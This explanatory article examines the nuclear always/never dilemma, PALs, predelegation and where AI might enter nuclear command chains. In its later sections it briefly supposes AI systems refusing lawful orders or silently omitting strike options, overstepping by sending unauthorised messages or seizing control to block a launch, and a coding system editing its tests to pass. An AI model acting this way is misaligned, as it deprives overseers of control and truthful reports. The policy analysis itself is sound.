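# The always/never dilemma: nuclear command and AI-operated forces

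## The two demands on nuclear command, and what AI-operated forces are

The always/never dilemma is the central problem of nuclear command and control, the arrangements through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. A nuclear-armed state needs its weapons to work every time its leadership lawfully orders their use, and never to go off at any other time. In an underground launch center, for example, two officers must each turn a key to launch a missile. If a genuine order arrives and one officer refuses to turn the key, the missile does not launch when the state needs it. If the message is forged, or was sent by mistake during an exercise, and both officers turn their keys, they launch a missile without authorization. Drilling crews to turn their keys without hesitation makes them less likely to refuse a genuine order but more likely to obey a forged one.

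Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, set out the always/never dilemma in 1992, most fully in his book *Guarding the Guardians*. Nuclear forces must always carry out a lawful, authenticated order, and must never act by accident, on a false order, or without authorization. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand from the same book, that civilian leaders should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. Some measures that tighten civilian control make the first two demands harder to reconcile.

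Feaver (2017) gave the reasons for each requirement in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. Deterrence depends on "always", because an adversary that believes a large or clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. "Never" is necessary because even one detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization.

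Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, follows Feaver in distinguishing two kinds of unwanted use: accidental use, which comes from sloppy handling or faulty design, and unauthorized use, in which military personnel fire without permission from political leaders. Somebody might subvert the chain of command for private ends, or a field commander close to defeat might fire to avert it. That commander could be loyal, so screening for loyalty does not remove the risk.

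### Positive and negative control

Strategists use "positive control" for measures that make sure weapons are used when ordered, such as hardened communications links and spare command posts. They use "negative control" for measures that prevent use nobody ordered, such as codes, locks and rules that require two people to act together. Officials also say "positive control" when they mean a leader's firm control of the weapons, and Arceneaux notes that writers have used both terms with several meanings. The "positive measures" in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), a directive on nuclear weapon safety, are negative control. They are meant to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, and to keep anyone from arming or launching one except on a war order or at the direction of competent authority.

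The two kinds of control conflict because most safeguards add a step between the order and the explosion, such as receiving a code or getting a second officer's agreement. Each step prevents some misuse but can also fail when the order is real. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes this tradeoff. Leaders who give lower commanders advance permission to fire can respond to an attack sooner, but fewer people can then prevent misuse. Leaders who tightly oversee how weapons are moved and used guard against misuse, but their force responds more slowly, and an enemy has a better chance of destroying the weapons or killing the leaders first.

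An ideal system would avoid the trade-off between "always" and "never". Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes it as one in which the highest political authority enables the use of nuclear weapons only at the moment it decides to use them. In war, however, an enemy may cut the communications links or kill the leader, so designers have to choose in advance what the force will do if that happens. A fail-safe force holds its fire once it loses contact with command, while a fail-deadly force leaves its crews able to fire. Feaver distinguishes failing safe from failing "impotent", where the force can no longer do its job. The two can look the same from the outside, because a force that doesn't fire has failed impotent if somebody wanted it to fire and failed safe if nobody did.

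Some safeguards serve the never requirement while barely weakening the always requirement. US warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes of altitude, that accompanies intended use. A warhead dropped by accident stays inert, while a launched one meets the conditions on its way to the target, so the sensors reduce reliability only by roughly the chance that they fail. Feaver told the senators that earlier generations had found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma. He also described what he called the paradox of control, in which higher command restricts its subordinates so tightly that they may be unable to do their jobs. This gives them more reason to devise work-arounds, which their superiors may not know of or fully understand. A strict rule can then do less to meet the never requirement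 than a looser one.

### Which orders count

"Always" does not mean that forces must obey every message. It covers orders that pass two separate tests, authenticity and lawfulness.

An order is authentic if it comes from someone with the authority to give it. In the United States, only the president can authorize nuclear use. The command system must then send the forces what John R. Harvey calls an authenticated presidential decision, in the form of an emergency action message. The crew uses codes to check that the message really comes from the president, a mechanical task it can finish quickly and with high confidence.

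Lawfulness is harder. Kehler (2017), a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, set out the rule in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*. US military law requires service members to follow orders that are legal and come from the proper authority, and to question and ultimately refuse orders that fail either test. The law of war applies to nuclear orders too, so they must satisfy military necessity, distinction (between military and civilian targets) and proportionality (between the expected harm to civilians and the military gain). Kehler said that legal advisers work with commanders throughout the planning, and that senior leaders must settle legal doubts on the crews' behalf during the decision process. The crews therefore rely on other people's legal judgment. Feaver was less sure that this would go smoothly. He asked whether each level of command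 would recognize a valid, authenticated order as legal, and whether the people at the bottom would carry it out.

A crew that declines a forged or plainly illegal order has met the never requirement and has not breached the always requirement. The force breaches the always requirement only if it fails to act on an order that is both authentic and lawful. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction, planners measure compliance with valid orders as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and take every action needed to commit a weapon when directed. That figure doesn't separate lost messages from unwilling crews. Only an unwilling crew is a refusal, meaning a failure to carry out a lawful order because someone or something in the chain declines.

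### What AI-operated forces are

An AI-operated force is a military force, nuclear or conventional, in which AI systems rather than people carry out orders to use weapons. No public source shows that AI controls nuclear weapons anywhere. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

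Computers are used throughout nuclear forces, and programmers wrote most of their instructions explicitly. Nearly all current AI instead relies on machine learning. As Lin explains, a machine-learning system adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in its training data, and then applies them to new inputs. People can in principle trace why a conventional program did what it did, but they generally cannot read the rules out of an advanced model's parameters. A commander therefore cannot tell by inspection whether such a system will obey, and has to test it.

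AI can take part in the use of weapons to three degrees, which people often run together.

*Advice to commanders.* The AI system informs people, who decide and act. Lin's examples include predicting which parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's flight path, combining sensor data that might show an incoming attack, and suggesting courses of action to commanders. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, had publicly made the case for advanced AI and data analytics in late 2024. An advisory system receives no order to fire, so it cannot refuse or exceed one. The danger is that it could mislead the people who decide, for example by making a false alarm seem certain. A force that uses AI only in this way is not AI-operated, because people still launch the weapons.

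*Execution of human orders.* A person decides, and the AI system does what the crew used to do. The always and never requirements apply here in their simplest form. The system violates the first if it declines a valid order and the second if it acts without one.

*Authority to decide.* People set the limits beforehand, and the AI system decides within them whether to use force. "Always" loses much of its meaning at this degree, because the system receives no specific order to obey. The main concerns are "never" and whether the limits covered the situation that came up.

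Lin knows of no serious proposal to hand the launch decision itself to a computer. Feaver testified that engineers had for decades been able to build a system with no human in the launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought doing so would be extremely foolhardy. He thinks people add risks to the sequence but also a chance to catch mistakes.

Government commitments cover these degrees unevenly. Lin quotes the 2022 US commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers advice as well as execution. Sources differ on the scope of the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes it as keeping human judgment in both the authorization and the execution of launches. AI Frontiers' *AI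 Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as covering only the authority to initiate a launch. On that narrower reading, a machine that carries out a human launch order would not breach the agreement. Neither commitment covers conventional weapons.

### How a language model comes to obey, and to refuse

Many military AI systems do one narrow job, such as picking out vehicles in a video feed. They can make mistakes, but nobody has trained them to refuse requests. Refusal becomes an issue with large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which developers increasingly connect to software tools so they can carry out tasks as well as write text.

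Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its parameters when its predictions are wrong. This model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. People or other models also grade its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answers that earn high grades more likely.

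Models learn to refuse through the same process. Developers choose requests that the model should turn down, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, include them in the training, and reward answers that decline. The finished model has a learned tendency to refuse such requests rather than a list of forbidden orders. This tendency usually carries over sensibly to new cases, but a model may decline a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one, or comply with a forbidden one in unusual wording. The word "refuses" describes the model's output and does not imply that it has a conscience. Companies can also put separate filters around a model or forbid certain uses by contract. In every case, the commander gives a lawful order and no action follows, so refusal in an AI-operated force includes refusal by the company behind the system. It does not include equipment failure.

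Training an AI model raises a similar dilemma to drilling a missile crew. Rewarding the model for refusing suspicious instructions will tend to make it refuse more genuine ones, and rewarding prompt compliance will tend to make it obey more forgeries. Better training can help the model tell genuine instructions from forged ones, which reduces the tradeoff but does not eliminate it.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or follows patterns of behavior, that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may work very capably at the wrong thing, which distinguishes misalignment from malfunction. A standard example is a coding system that is asked to make a program pass its tests and edits the tests instead. Misalignment usually starts from a gap between what developers want and what they can measure and reward.

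People can also disagree about whose intentions count. Suppose a company trains a model to avoid contributing to violence, and an army then gives the model a lawful order to strike. If the model declines, it is behaving as its developer intended but still fails the always requirement. Misalignment is therefore one of several possible causes of refusal. It is also one possible cause of unauthorized action, meaning a use of force, or a step towards one, that nobody with the authority to order it has ordered.

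### Conventional forces

Conventional forces face the same two demands. An artillery commander wants the guns to fire on order and not to fire during a ceasefire. But armies rarely call this a dilemma, because they can survive individual mistakes. Feaver and Geers similarly argue that the always/never dilemma does not arise with cyber weapons as it does with nuclear weapons, because cyber attacks pose no comparable threat to the country's existence and the United States lives with low-level attacks every day. By contrast, the US military has prepared for nuclear war but has not fought one since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

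An AI-operated drone unit presents a milder problem than an AI-operated missile field in two respects. A single wrongful shot does far less harm, and frequent use exposes errors. If a drone system fires wrongly once in a thousand engagements, a unit that fights ten thousand engagements will make about ten mistakes, and investigators can examine each one. A nuclear force may never have an engagement to learn from. Frequent use also makes a literal "never" unattainable in conventional war, so the requirement becomes an error rate that commanders accept and the law permits.

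AI weakens this reassurance. Soldiers mostly fail one at a time and for their own reasons. A thousand drones running copies of one model share its training, so one flaw in the model, or one policy change at its supplier, could stop or misdirect them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Mistakes in a conventional conflict can also lead to nuclear war. Lin considers nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional conflict than to start without one. He imagines a future AI system with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that supply targeting data for conventional weapons. If the other side also uses those satellites to support its nuclear forces, it could take the attacks as a strategic threat. Such a system would add to nuclear risk even though it has no role in nuclear command.

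## Codes, crews and advance permission: how nuclear forces balance the two failures

Nuclear-armed states have so far met the always and never requirements by combining human crews with locks, staffing rules, coded orders, sensors and spare communications links.

### Locks on the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock on a nuclear weapon that keeps it unusable until somebody enters a code that higher command holds. The United States Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines PALs as "coded switches" that supplement administrative controls, the rules that already govern who may use a weapon. With a PAL in place, soldiers can guard a bomb, move it and load it onto an aircraft without being able to set it off.

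The United States first wanted PALs because of its allies. It had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and President Kennedy halted the dispersal after a congressional committee reported on how the allies were holding them. In June 1962 he ordered the locks in *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, reproduced by Interhack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who has studied the public record on PALs, gives their original name as "Prohibited Action Link". Officials later chose a less restrictive-sounding name, hoping to win over the military. Bellovin also lists enemy countries, terrorists, and American troops who go rogue or act under pressure among those a PAL should stop.

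PALs do make the always requirement harder to meet, as the Joint Chiefs feared. A unit can't use a locked weapon without the code, and it may need the code just as the enemy is destroying headquarters and jamming radios. A battery that loses contact an hour before enemy tanks arrive will lose its weapons unused.

How well PALs serve the never requirement depends partly on how hard they are to defeat. Modern PALs allow only a few attempts at the code. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Narang, more cautiously, says specialists have always accepted that PALs delay use rather than prevent it. Both can be right, since a PAL that stops a thief with an hour may not stop a state's own technicians with several weeks.

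Who holds the codes matters just as much. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* gives Pakistan as an example. The general who ran its nuclear forces until 2013 said that its locks need twelve-character codes. But another retired general suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the codes and that junior officers can assemble them on their commanders' orders. Technical teams on the bases can probably bypass the locks altogether. Such locks protect against theft but do little to prevent the unit that holds a weapon from using it without permission.

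Not all US nuclear forces got PALs. According to Feaver (2017), the United States fitted them in the later Cold War to weapons in remote places near potential battlefields, where an enemy or a thief might seize them. Ballistic-missile submarines went without PALs throughout the Cold War, and Narang notes that their crews could have fired even after losing contact with national command. He attributes this to the severity of the Soviet threat and to American confidence in the crews and their procedures. Location matters too, because a submarine on patrol is hard to overrun or rob, and hard to send a code to while submerged. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that PALs were "not relevant" to its own submarines, which had none, because so many crew members must act together to launch.

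The record on land-based missiles is less clear. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, had set the codes protecting its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with other "use control systems". A PAL is part of the warhead, while other controls can sit in the missile or its launch equipment. Blair's claim is therefore weak evidence about PALs. If he was right, the command had still bypassed a lock that it thought might hinder a launch, the kind of workaround that Feaver's paradox of control predicts.

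### Two people and a coded message

The two-person rule prevents anyone from reaching, moving or firing a nuclear weapon alone. It protects against an officer who is disloyal, deranged or mistaken, because a second person must take part and can object. India applies the rule at each of four steps towards use: arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and handing them to the military. Arceneaux reports that each step also needs authorization from the prime minister's office. Pakistan requires two or three people at every step.

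South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them, took the idea further. Giles Arceneaux and Peter Feaver describe its system in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). The president had to give simultaneous orders to two ministers, who then passed authentication codes down parallel chains that included the armed forces, the atomic energy corporation and the state arms company. Staff kept each bomb in two halves, in separate vaults. Together, these measures prevented any one minister or general from assembling a weapon.

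The two-person rule can also prevent a genuine launch if either person refuses, freezes or is dead. It gives little protection against an error that both people share. For example, a convincing forged order could deceive both officers in a launch center, because they read the same message.

Coded orders address forgery. A code can authenticate an order, so that the crew knows it is genuine, or enable the weapon, so that it works. In Cold War France, the president held a code that would have shown that an order came from him, but Arceneaux and Feaver report that military operators could apparently have launched without waiting for it. Such a code protects against forgery only if the crew refuses to launch without it. In China, by their account, a launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. This takes the choice away from the crew, but an error in a genuine order can then stop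 the launch, and messages may well arrive damaged during a nuclear war.

### Sensors and spare channels

The sensors that keep a dropped warhead inert interfere little with the always requirement, but they protect only against accidents. If a crew launches a missile without authorization, the warhead goes through the flight conditions that the sensors check for and arms normally. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, lists other protections against accidents, including explosives that are hard to set off by mistake and warhead cores that resist fire. He treats these technologies separately from the procedures that guard against mistakes and deliberate misuse.

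Duplicated communications serve the always requirement because if an enemy destroys one radio link or command post, the order can travel through another. *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) lists US command posts including the National Military Command Center, a Global Operations Center and an airborne center, which an enemy cannot target like a fixed building. Spare channels weaken the never requirement less than looser locks would, because they do not in themselves give anyone new power to fire, but they do give a forger or an intruder more places to try.

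Feaver and Geers argue that hardening communications against every worst case would also be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers could do it.

### Assertive and delegative control

Assertive control keeps the ability to use nuclear weapons with the top leadership, through measures such as permissive action links (PALs) and storing warheads away from missiles. It favors "never" and accepts the risk that the force cannot be used when needed. Delegative control passes that ability down to lower commanders. It favors "always" and relies on their discipline to prevent unauthorized use.

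In both definitions, the ability to fire matters more than the right to. A British submarine commander has no right to launch on his own initiative in peacetime, but he and his crew have everything they need to launch. Britain's system is therefore delegative, even though only the prime minister can authorize nuclear use.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

In the 1950s a surprise Soviet attack might have killed the US president before he could order a response. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if Washington was destroyed. President Eisenhower adopted predelegation, or advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Instructions issued under an authorization of May 22, 1957 let the armed forces use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision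 by the president or his successor. Eisenhower told his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, that he had written parts of the instructions himself, and asked Gates to make sure all the commanders understood them the same way.

Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. This authority served the always requirement because an enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his telephone lines. It also kept retaliation legal, because the advance instructions replaced the order the president would presumably have given.

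The alternatives to predelegation had serious flaws. Presidential succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of those people would have been ready to manage a nuclear war, even if they were alive and reachable. Command could instead pass automatically from the president to the defense secretary and then to the next most senior officer, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would accept this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. If communication links failed and recovered repeatedly, several of these people might each believe they were in charge. Predelegation avoided these problems and cost almost nothing.

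But predelegation weakened the never requirement in two ways. A commander who must be able to act after losing all contact cannot wait for a code from above, so a PAL cannot be allowed to block him. He must also be able to send his crews an order they will accept as genuine, so authentication cannot protect them against him, because an order that breaks his instructions looks the same as one that follows them. Much therefore depended on the integrity and judgment of a handful of generals.

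In 1957, LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Feaver and Geers say he came to believe he had the authority in practice. LeMay was loyal and thought he would be defending the country, but his plan was worrying because a strike on aircraft that had not yet attacked would have started a nuclear war, and presidents expect to make that decision themselves. His successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

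Writing the conditions in advance was also hard because planners had to guess at situations nobody had seen. Project Furtherance, a since-declassified plan, covered what to do if the president was dead or could not be found. In certain circumstances it provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond to one country without attacking the other, and keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Followed literally, the earlier plan could have led to nuclear strikes on China after a Soviet attack that China had no part in. Planners could tighten the conditions to keep commanders from interpreting their orders broadly, but they then risked preventing retaliation in a case they had overlooked.

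Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation was much stronger for air defense missiles with nuclear warheads than for weapons aimed at enemy territory. The air defense missiles had only a short time in which to work and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, while an unauthorized launch at enemy territory would create far more pressure to escalate. Eisenhower accepted predelegation reluctantly even for the defensive weapons, and he worried about authorizing explosions that would threaten allied countries.

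The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of these permissions. War planners were still debating predelegation in the 1980s, and the public does not know whether any of these permissions remain in effect. The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with Perimeter, a partly automatic system often called "Dead Hand".

### When leaders give up control

Predelegation is less unusual than it can look if, as Narang argues, every nuclear state eventually gives up control over the ability to fire, whatever its formal rules on authority. A president cannot personally launch a missile, so at some point the people holding the weapons must become able to use them. In Narang's view, states differ in when they let this happen.

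The United States during the Cold War and Britain delegated control of nuclear weapons in peacetime. Narang calls them confident delegators, and says the risk for such states is that they grow complacent and small chances of misuse add up over the years. He cites a 2007 incident in which a bomber crew unknowingly flew nuclear-armed missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana. A state might also delegate in peacetime out of fear that its communications would not survive the first attack. He thinks Pakistan may have done so briefly after its 1998 nuclear tests, when it was soon fighting India without a dedicated nuclear command system.

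Narang expects that Pakistan and North Korea today would delegate authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles are meant to stop an Indian armored advance, so units on the battlefield have to be able to use them even if they lose contact with headquarters. He estimates that Pakistan could then have ten thresholds for nuclear use instead of one, because every brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the advance threatened the country's existence.

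Israel in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s fall in the middle. Their weapons were partly meant to frighten the United States into helping them, so they had no reason to prepare one until a war was going badly. China is at the far end. It has historically kept warheads apart from its missiles and planned to release them only very late, possibly after absorbing a nuclear strike. Narang notes that releasing weapons this late is as demanding as confident peacetime delegation, because the command system has to keep working after an attack.

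Arceneaux reduces the timing to three types. He first set them out in Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, his doctoral dissertation.

| Type | When crews become able to fire | Weapons in peacetime | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled, with few or no locks | United Kingdom | Accidental or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Stored in parts close together, with locks that local teams can bypass | Pakistan | Unintended escalation |
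| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Stored in dispersed parts, with strong locks | India | An attack that destroys the leadership or its links |

In the conditional type, the changeover itself is dangerous. A state that begins attaching warheads to missiles may only want to protect its deterrent, but its opponent sees preparations for an attack and may strike first. Political leaders' control over the weapons also weakens just when information is least reliable.

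Arceneaux explains a state's choice of type by whether it faces a stronger conventional army next door, whether its regime faces threats at home, and how independent its military is. The scheme correctly predicts nine of the ten outcomes he examined, but the sample is small and the states keep much of the evidence secret. Britain fits the scheme because it faced neither threat and its armed forces had long run their own affairs. The Royal Air Force took custody of complete nuclear weapons with no electronic locks, and the services later resisted PALs.

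Narang and Arceneaux disagree about India. Arceneaux classes it as assertive, partly from interviews with retired officials who expect tight political control to continue. Narang thinks India may delegate earlier than its doctrine suggests, especially once missile submarines leave port. India is moving to missiles that sit in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached, so it can no longer rely on storing the parts separately. Control then depends on codes and procedures, which outsiders cannot easily check, and officials have reason to describe their control as firm.

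According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, US safeguards concentrate on preventing nuclear use before the president authorizes it. By the article's account, the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a nuclear war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow.

### What the crews added

There is little public evidence of how reliably crews would fire. The film *WarGames* (1983) opens with an officer who will not turn his key in what proves to be a drill, but no well-documented public figure shows how often real launch crews hesitated or refused in tests. In 2013 the US Air Force took launch officers at Minot off duty after a weak showing in an inspection of their launch skills, but this tested their competence, not their willingness to fire. Drills can't answer the question either, since a crew that knows it is launching an unarmed missile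 towards a test range has no reason to refuse.

Real alarms provide better evidence. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow received satellite signals indicating that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he could not confirm this. He later explained that a real American attack was very unlikely to start with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had apparently caused the signals, which the satellite system registered as rocket exhaust. Petrov controlled no weapons, but if he had reported an attack, he could have helped start the process leading to a launch order.

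In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. One officer on board recalled that the captain, believing war might have begun, ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer traveling on the submarine, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the submarine came to firing, but they agree that the decision rested with the officers on board. A lock on the torpedo could have stopped them from firing it only if the code had been kept off the submarine.

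Petrov asked whether the warning made sense as part of a war plan, and Arkhipov reportedly doubted that the explosions around his submarine meant war. An engineer could not easily have built either judgment into the equipment. A PAL checks whether a code is correct, and it will accept a correct code from a thief or from a general who has misread a radar screen.

People also get these judgments wrong. LeMay himself leaned towards a first strike, and one of Narang's ten Pakistani brigadiers could mistake a local defeat for the end of the country. Human crews share training and see only the information that reaches them, so they are not fully independent checks.

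Still, an order for nuclear use passes through several people before anything launches. An officer at a command post sends it, the crew authenticates it, and at least two people must act together to carry it out. Each may know something the others do not, or lose their nerve at a different point, and each can stop to ask whether the order is real.

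## From order to action: where AI enters the chain of command

A US nuclear order depends on a chain of people, from the officers who watch for an attack to the crews who launch. The public knows more about this chain than about most others, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces it through an imagined Russian first strike. Suppose satellites detect missiles rising from Russia and the president decides to respond. AI could do some of the work at every step, and its failures would differ from step to step.

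### Warning and advice

Satellites that sense the heat of rocket exhaust would probably give the first sign of an attack. Officers would then look for confirmation from a second, independent source, such as ground radar. A missile fired from another continent would give them about 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and one fired from a submarine may give them only a few.

Computers have filtered these signals since the Cold War, and machine learning might do it better. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. But deciding whether a launch is an attack also requires political and military context, which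 the software may lack.

Lin illustrates the problem with a false alarm from November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer. He argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that sensors would produce during an attack. Catching the mistake required looking beyond the sensor data. AI could also weaken the rule about independent sources. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in that model can produce two false confirmations.

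A system that only reports has no order to refuse or exceed. It could take an unauthorized action only if it could also carry out measures by itself, such as putting missile units on higher alert.

The president next takes advice in a series of scripted conferences, held over secure links with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. He can choose from prepared strike options or from options that planners adapt to the crisis. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that AI could recommend options and identify targets that other weapons had already destroyed.

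An AI system that drafts these options could refuse the planner's instruction to write some of them, and the president might never learn that an option was missing. An AI agent, which can operate software as well as produce text, could also overstep by sending preparatory messages to units before the president had chosen an option.

### Decision and authentication

A state could in principle give an AI system advance permission to strike under stated conditions without a decision by the president, much as Eisenhower gave such permission to his generals. The system might then strike when the conditions only appeared to be met, or fail to strike when they were met.

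Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official interviewed with Vaddi, sees little reason for the United States to automate this part of the chain because he is confident that American crews would follow a presidential order. He thinks Russia built its partly automatic system because it did not trust its people to use the weapons.

After making the decision, the president proves who he is with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center, working with Strategic Command, then sends the emergency action message, and crews verify it against codes they already hold under seal.

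An authentication code either matches or does not. An AI system could look for other signs of fraud, such as an unusual route or a strange pattern of messages, but it would produce only an estimate. Its effect depends on how engineers combine it with the code check. If a message must pass both checks, the AI system can only cause more rejections. It might refuse a genuine order that looks odd because half the communications network has been destroyed. If the AI system's approval can replace a damaged code, more genuine orders will get through, but a forger will have a second way to get a false order accepted.

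### Lawfulness and interpretation

Military lawyers review strike plans in advance, and crews rely on that review. The emergency action message is short and coded, so it does not give the crew the facts they would need to repeat it. An AI system in the crew's place would also lack those facts, including the target, the expected civilian deaths and the military purpose. Even with them, it might refuse a lawful order because it misjudged the facts or because its developer had trained it to avoid contributing to mass killing. A system that always assumed orders were lawful would never refuse on legal grounds, but it would also carry out illegal orders.

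Interpretation matters little when an order names a prepared option, because planners have already fixed the targets, but it would matter much more if weapons searched for their own. Vaddi imagines a president approving an attack on China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit each target without anyone approving the individual strikes. He says no US nuclear delivery system works this way today, and he was thinking roughly 30 years ahead.

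Such a system would have to work out what the president's approval covered. Suppose it finds a missile launcher that has crossed into a neighboring country, or one that might carry only conventional missiles. It could read the order too narrowly and spare a target the president meant to destroy, or read it too broadly and take an unauthorized action, even though it was activated by a valid order.

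### Execution and recall

Today, crews in launch centers, submarines and bombers carry out the order to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could replace any of these crews. If it failed, it might not launch when ordered, or it might launch without authorization.

AI outside the crew's position could also disrupt a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop where participants discussed the possibility that an AI agent could take over the system and prevent a launch. Hays warns of the opposite danger, that an attacker might corrupt or deceive the software that controls the final arming of a weapon. He also notes that engineers designed permissive action links partly to slow the process and leave time for human oversight. An AI system tuned for speed may remove that delay.

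Conventional forces already face the problem of speed. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported a concern raised at a Washington hearing that September. If targets arrive faster than officers can check them, the officers may approve them without really judging them.

The president may also change his mind. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can disable an intercontinental ballistic missile after launch. A recall therefore works for only part of the force, and crews have to authenticate it like any other order.

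Obeying a recall means calling off an attack. If a bomber crew ignores a genuine recall and attacks, it acts without authorization, because the president has withdrawn his permission. If it obeys a forged recall, it fails to carry out a lawful order. An AI system flying the bomber could make either mistake. If its designers train it to distrust late changes to its orders, both an enemy and the president will find it harder to call off the attack. The same applies to a drone that circles while it waits for a target.

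### What AI does in nuclear command today

The 30 participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that parts of nuclear command already use AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. The workshop report describes the AI that the United States uses as "classic" AI, which follows rules that people programmed. One example is software that combines data from several command centers. The report says the United States is probably working on machine learning, but that it is unclear whether officials are considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the US command system was too old to run modern AI.

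Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, wrote later in 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. The two accounts can both be right if he meant newer, machine-learning systems. Whether nuclear command already uses AI depends partly on whether software that follows fixed rules counts as AI.

General Cotton gave the clearest official statement in March 2025, when he told senators that Strategic Command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had still made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

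Later reports are consistent with this. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including on cybersecurity. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Public evidence therefore places AI at the warning step, with growing interest in using it for advice.

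### What governments have promised

The US promise began as a minor item. In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended that the government restrict AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls proposing a similar statement at the White House that year, and defense officials wondering why anyone would want to use AI that way. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out US nuclear policy, included the promise. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

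Biden and Xi followed with a statement in November 2024. According to China's account, which Lin quotes, the two leaders stressed human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan describes the agreement as covering execution, which those words do not mention. Vaddi called the statement much simpler than the American promise and would not call it an agreement, but he counted it as a success that both governments had published the same sentence.

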